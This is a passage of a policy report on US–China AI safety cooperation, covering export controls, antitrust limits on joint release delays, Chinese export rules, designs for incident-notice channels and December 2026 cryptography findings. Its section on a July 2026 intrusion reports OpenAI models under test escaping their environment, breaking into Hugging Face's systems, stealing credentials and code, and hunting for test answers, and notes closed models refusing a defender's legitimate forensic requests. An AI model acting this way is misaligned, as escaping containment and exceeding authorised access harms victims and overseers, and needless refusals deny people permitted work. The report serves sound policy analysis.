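The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover goods, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Most ordinary technology can go to China without a licence, but the Entity List restricts what particular recipients can receive. The department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and sending it anything the regulations cover now requires a licence. Two months later, the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA.

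| Item | Chinese partner not on the Entity List | Zhipu | Main obstacle in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Free to share | Free to share | Fear of political criticism |
| Unpublished test for biological or chemical risk | Depends on the contents | Licence normally needed | Fear of helping a weapon maker |
| Access to a closed model | Probably no licence needed | Probably no licence needed, but less certain | Company terms |
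| Unpublished model weights | Usually no licence needed, unless the government orders one | Licence needed | Commercial secrecy |

A published paper is outside the regulations, so the Entity List does not apply to it. The exemption also covers a draft sent to foreign co-authors or a journal, as long as the authors intend to publish it. Anthropic's terms do not restrict reading the company's research, because they govern the use of Claude. The exemption does not cover conversations that go beyond the paper. An engineer who explains an unpublished method to a foreign attendee after a conference talk may be exporting technology, even if the conference is in California, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

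**An unpublished test for biological or chemical risk** needs more care. It might consist of several hundred questions with model answers. The export rules control information needed to produce certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and good model answers could contain some of it. A laboratory would need a licence to send that information to any Chinese partner. An explanation of how to count refusals, or how to stop a grader from mistaking caution for ignorance, is ordinary technology that a university in Shanghai could probably receive without a licence.

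Zhipu could not receive even the grading method without a licence unless it was published. The simplest answer is to publish the method and keep the dangerous questions private. A 2022 rule also lets American companies release ordinary technology to listed organisations for joint work on international standards, which might suit work on a common testing method. Commerce can also write privately to a company and require a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. It has done so fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

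The law is least settled on access to closed models. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the software or the technology behind it. The June letter to Anthropic was based on the opposite view. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

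The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible. The essay points out that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in America as an export. The essay's argument seems stronger, and Congress has been considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department clearly had that power. A customer sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later without giving up its legal claim.

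So a laboratory that let Fudan University test a closed model through an API would probably break no export rule, though it might break its own terms. Anthropic could waive its terms for a chosen partner, as it relaxed its safeguards for OpenAI's testers in 2025, and export law would not prevent this unless another letter arrived. Companies often go further than any rule requires. JPMorganChase, an American bank, removed Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff may use, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

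**Model weights** are the closest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a control category for the weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced it, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the November rule formally abolished it. Sending unpublished weights to Zhipu still requires a licence. A sender usually needs no licence to send them to an unlisted Chinese company if it has no reason to expect a military or intelligence use. Commerce would very likely send a letter, however, as soon as it heard of the plan. The rules do not cover weights that a developer has already released publicly, just as they do not cover published papers.

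American laboratories do not want to give their model weights to a Chinese competitor, so the gap in the law has had little effect. They worry more about the status of a partner's subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, as Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The government suspended the rule in November 2025 for one year. A laboratory that wants to deal with a part-owned affiliate of Zhipu should therefore first check whether the rule is back in force.

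### Agreements to hold back a release

A developer can delay its own model for any reason, but two competitors that agree to delay theirs may break competition law, because customers then have less choice. In the United States the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

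An agreement between OpenAI and DeepSeek not to release any model above a certain hacking ability would face a similar objection. It would be easier to defend if it were short-lived, public and tied to a particular repair, but courts have little experience of such cases. American law also covers agreements made abroad that affect the American market, so working with a foreign partner does not avoid the problem. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans competitors from agreeing to limit sales or the development of new technology, though it allows exemptions for common standards and some public-interest purposes.

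Other kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. Companies can usually agree on how to measure a danger, warn each other about a jailbreak, or test each other's models, as long as each then decides alone what to release. American law limits the damages a joint research venture or standards body can face if it notifies the government in advance. But it is unclear enough which cooperation is legal that the Frontier Model Forum has asked Congress for guidance.

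A government can solve the problem by making the delay compulsory, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Encouragement from an official does not give them that protection. OpenAI took little risk when it held back GPT-5.6, because the government had asked it to and it had made no agreement with a rival. The protection a law gives is one good reason to prefer a "legal compact", which the London scientists wanted, to a private promise.

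### Limits on the Chinese side

China sorts technology exports into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export everything else after registering the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. In July 2026 regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about new limits on transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies.

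The proposed ban covers AI that generates malicious code, as well as the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence. The public could comment on the plan until 15 November, but its registration rule took effect at once. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price, under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026").

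The exemptions are generous to safety research. The controls do not cover work already made public through open-source release or an academic paper. A ministry spokesman told Xinhua that new open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards would get automatic licences. Access through an API, app or website would not count as exporting the model, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would.

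China's draft is therefore clearer about APIs than American law. If the final version keeps this exemption, Zhipu could let an American laboratory test an unreleased model through an API without an export licence, but would have to check the rules before sending the weights privately. Cybersecurity would be the hardest subject for a joint project, because a useful hacking test may include malicious code or automated methods for finding flaws, which the ministry wants to control.

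Laws on data and secrecy are vaguer and probably discourage more people. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs an official security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and a separate law restricts the export of personal information. Sending invented test questions should be no problem, but sending real users' conversations with a chatbot might be. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also makes organisations protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The 2023 counter-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security and interests. A test showing that a Chinese model can break into a power company's network might fall under any of these laws, and a company's lawyers could hardly rule that out in advance.

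Unpublished instructions from the Chinese authorities also limit travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that America might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met. American nuclear scientists followed much the same procedure in the 1990s, and their workshops in China still took place. An American laboratory that wants Chinese engineers to attend a meeting would do better to invite them to Singapore than to San Francisco, and to send the agenda early enough for their employers to clear it.

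## The Hugging Face intrusion and proposals for incident notices

A warning about a dangerous AI event is only useful if it arrives quickly, whereas a joint test can wait for a licence or a meeting in Singapore. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model from Zhipu because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its requests. Researchers have proposed ways for the United States and China to warn each other of such events, but most of the proposals would connect governments and give companies a supporting role.

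### Who told whom

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. They got out of their closed test environment and went looking for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The companies' own accounts give this sequence:

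- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that it had removed the intruder and informed law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test, and they began shutting it down. They did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.
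- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had saved, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies realised that they were probably looking at the same event.
- **21 July.** OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the intrusion.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of hacking test, but they decided it did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

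Once the companies had traced the breach to OpenAI's models, they quickly agreed it was an accident. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A Chinese company might have been less ready to believe this of an American laboratory.

### A Chinese model on Hugging Face's machines

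Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. It first sent the records to leading models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but its later report identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

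Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and none of the attack data left the company. With the help of AI agents, it finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The analysis showed which credentials the intruder had touched and which of the intruder's actions were decoys.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *Foreign Policy* that Zhipu's model, GLM-5.2, had helped to contain the OpenAI agent, and called this a sign of the importance of international cooperation. The claim about containment is fair, if slightly generous. Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws and rebuilt the machines, and GLM-5.2 helped them work out which credentials they needed to replace.

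The case is weaker evidence for cooperation, since Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no contact with Zhipu. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Zhipu had published the weights, and another capable open-weight model might have worked too. An attacker could also download GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face suspected at first that the intruder might be running on an open-weight model.

Delangue described the incident to the UN Security Council in September and argued that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. His company's business depends on open models, but he had identified a real problem for defenders. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. A Chinese company under attack could not expect similar access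 from Anthropic, whose terms exclude it.

Zhipu had its own reason to want a warning, because it distributes its models through Hugging Face. An intruder who altered the published weights could have harmed everyone who downloaded them. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering, and Zhipu learned this from the public post of 16 July.

### The parts of an incident notice

Before either side can send an incident notice, both have to agree on what triggers it, who sends and receives it, what it contains, how the receiver can confirm it and what the sender may keep private.

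In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the American institute IAPS propose sending a notice when an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, is compromised or is misused in a way that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

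The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, would make developers report events that cause ten deaths or $100 million in damage, as well as some kinds of loss of control, but only if they happen outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This definition could exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a structured test, even though the sponsors cited it when they introduced the bill. They had drafted the text before either company disclosed the intrusion. Laboratories might do better to base incident notices on the kind of event, such as a model under test entering someone else's system, because staff can recognise that before they have worked out the damage.

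The developer would normally send the first notice, to its own government. Laws increasingly require this. California makes developers report critical safety incidents, New York's new law gives them about 72 hours to report, and Chinese rules also require rapid reports of serious cases, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Companies have also made voluntary promises, mostly to notify governments. In 2025 Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than its standard level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

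In July 2026, however, the victim raised the alarm four days before OpenAI understood its part in the event. A channel that accepted notices only from developers would have excluded the first warning.

The notice should explain what happened, whether it is still going on and what others should look for in their own records, such as suspicious accounts or internet addresses. It also needs a reference number, because the facts will change. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face added a detailed timeline on 27 July, later corrected its statement of how long the intrusion had lasted, and on 30 July corrected what it had written about outside parties.

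Choosing who should receive incident notices is difficult in both countries. Expertise in model testing and the authority to act often belong to different officials, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. At least nine American bodies have some part in the work, and none is clearly in charge of it. As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff their planned incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

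OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by matching credentials that OpenAI had with those Hugging Face had replaced after the theft. Neither company had to open its systems to the other. An American and a Chinese company could confirm an incident notice in the same way.

The sender of a notice could withhold the model's weights, its full capabilities, customer data and any unpatched flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to the maker of the affected software so that it could fix them. Export law may also limit the technical detail in a notice.

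### Designs for a bilateral channel

Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel that carries only urgent technical facts. On the American side, the State Department could run it with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already deals with the main developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could do the same with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. The channel would not handle intelligence, arguments about blame, or attacks that one state had attributed to the other. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political crisis.

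In September 2026, IAPS published a broader plan by Godek and Elmgren, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It proposes a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. The body would be modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea.

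Xiao suggests a smaller first step, in which relevant agencies in each country name emergency contact points that could later grow into a formal crisis channel. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said countries should create a global alert system, but only after they have made some small agreements and learned to verify them.

| Design | Who would be in contact | Role of companies |
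|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Foreign ministries, supported by technical agencies | Give information to their own government |
| Godek and Elmgren | A coordinating group and specialist subgroups | Send representatives to the subgroups |
| Xiao | Emergency contacts at government agencies | Advise officials through more regular links |

Godek and Elmgren give companies the largest role, which should produce better definitions and more useful reviews. But it would also require American developers to meet with Chinese companies they accuse of distillation. Elmgren and Koh's channel would be easier to start and is closer to the advice of MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiated commitments.

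In all three designs, notices between OpenAI and Zhipu would pass through a government. The laboratories could add a direct line by each naming a security contact and agreeing to call when one company's models or accounts turn up in the other's systems. This would extend what security teams already do. OpenAI's models had also used four accounts on other online services, and the company promised to notify the owners directly. If one of those services had been Chinese, OpenAI would have needed a contact there.

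### The July case in Elmgren and Koh's channel

If this channel had existed in July and the models had also entered a Chinese company's systems, OpenAI would have told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 20 July. The center's specialists would have judged how serious the event was. The State Department would then have sent a notice to the Chinese foreign ministry, and the Cyberspace Administration would have passed it to the company.

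| Part of the notice | What it could contain on 20 July | What OpenAI could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI models under test entered other companies' systems without authorisation | The flaws they used |
| Status | Test blocked, investigation continuing | Details of OpenAI's own security |
| Traces | Accounts and addresses to search for | Stolen credentials and customers' data |
| Cause | Not yet established | The models' full abilities |

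The case probably would not have met the trigger. By 20 July Hugging Face had removed the intruder, and the known damage did not call for a large-scale response. An official who read the definition strictly would have sent nothing. But Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, so a lesser event might still have been shared as routine information.

A message that passed through two ministries would also have been slow, and might have reached the Chinese company after OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

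The channel could have done more good between 16 and 20 July, when the victim knew an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. A Chinese bank might have spent those days suspecting the American government. It would most urgently have needed to know whether an American laboratory had lost control of a model, and a request for laboratories to check their records could have answered that sooner. But such a request comes close to attribution, which Elmgren and Koh exclude from the channel. They have good reason to avoid arguments about blame, though an exception for this question would make the channel much more useful to victims.

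### The unanswered call of 2023

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese armed forces did not take a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Elmgren and Koh write that China left the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two defence ministries, "dormant" during the crisis without formally suspending it. Even in normal times, a call on the link requires 48 hours' notice.

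The two countries therefore had a channel, but one of them chose not to use it. Elmgren and Koh report that another hotline also went unanswered in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Refusing a call is an easy way for a government to show anger, and a dispute over Taiwan or chips could leave an AI notice unanswered in the same way.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) proposes that Washington and Beijing communicate regularly, even when there is no emergency. The two governments could send a test message every month, exchange reports of minor incidents and rehearse their response to an invented one. Staff would get to know one another and agree on what their terms mean, and an unanswered test message would reveal a broken link before an emergency.

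A government could still deliberately cut off a channel that is in routine use. In 2022 China responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren use as their model. A separate line between companies or research institutes might survive such a dispute, as civilian nuclear contacts recovered after 1999. Unlike a leader's telephone call, a written notice would reach an engineer who can act on the warning even if nobody is allowed to reply.

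### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

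The government had mentioned the findings three days earlier in two notices. In one, three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and the companies and officials then coordinated their statements, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*. A Chinese official who received both notices through an incident channel would not have known which to believe.

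Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December weaknesses did, so publishing the methods behind them could have helped attackers before defenders had switched.

Under Elmgren and Koh's definition this was not an incident, because nothing had malfunctioned and the companies saw no immediate danger. It fits Xiao's proposal better, since she would include notices of vulnerabilities. What a Chinese laboratory could safely have learned depends on the date:

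- **At the time of discovery,** almost nothing about the weaknesses. The name of an algorithm would tell skilled researchers where to look, and the Chinese government would probably learn it too.
- **Just before 2 December,** the contents of the public warning: some current cryptography is weak, the post-quantum standards are not affected, and it is time to switch. This would have revealed little that was not about to become public, though a leak could have moved markets early.
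- **After the main systems have switched,** the names of the algorithms and eventually the methods. Many organisations will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI, so this may not be safe in 2027.

A Chinese laboratory would also want proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The Americans might not have to share the code. The Chinese laboratory could create a new key and ask them to forge a signature for it, which would prove that the attack works without showing how. But Green points out that an attack that only speeds up the work is much harder to check, and experts may have to examine the proof itself. If the December findings are of this kind, the Americans could not prove them without revealing the method.

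A warning about the models would have been easier to share than one about the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so they need to know about such an ability before a release. As soon as the American companies were sure of it, they could have told DeepSeek and Moonshot that the strongest models can now find new weaknesses in working cryptography and that developers should test for this before publishing weights. They could have done so without sharing any algorithm or method. By 5 December the companies had publicly disclosed the ability, but not how to test for it.
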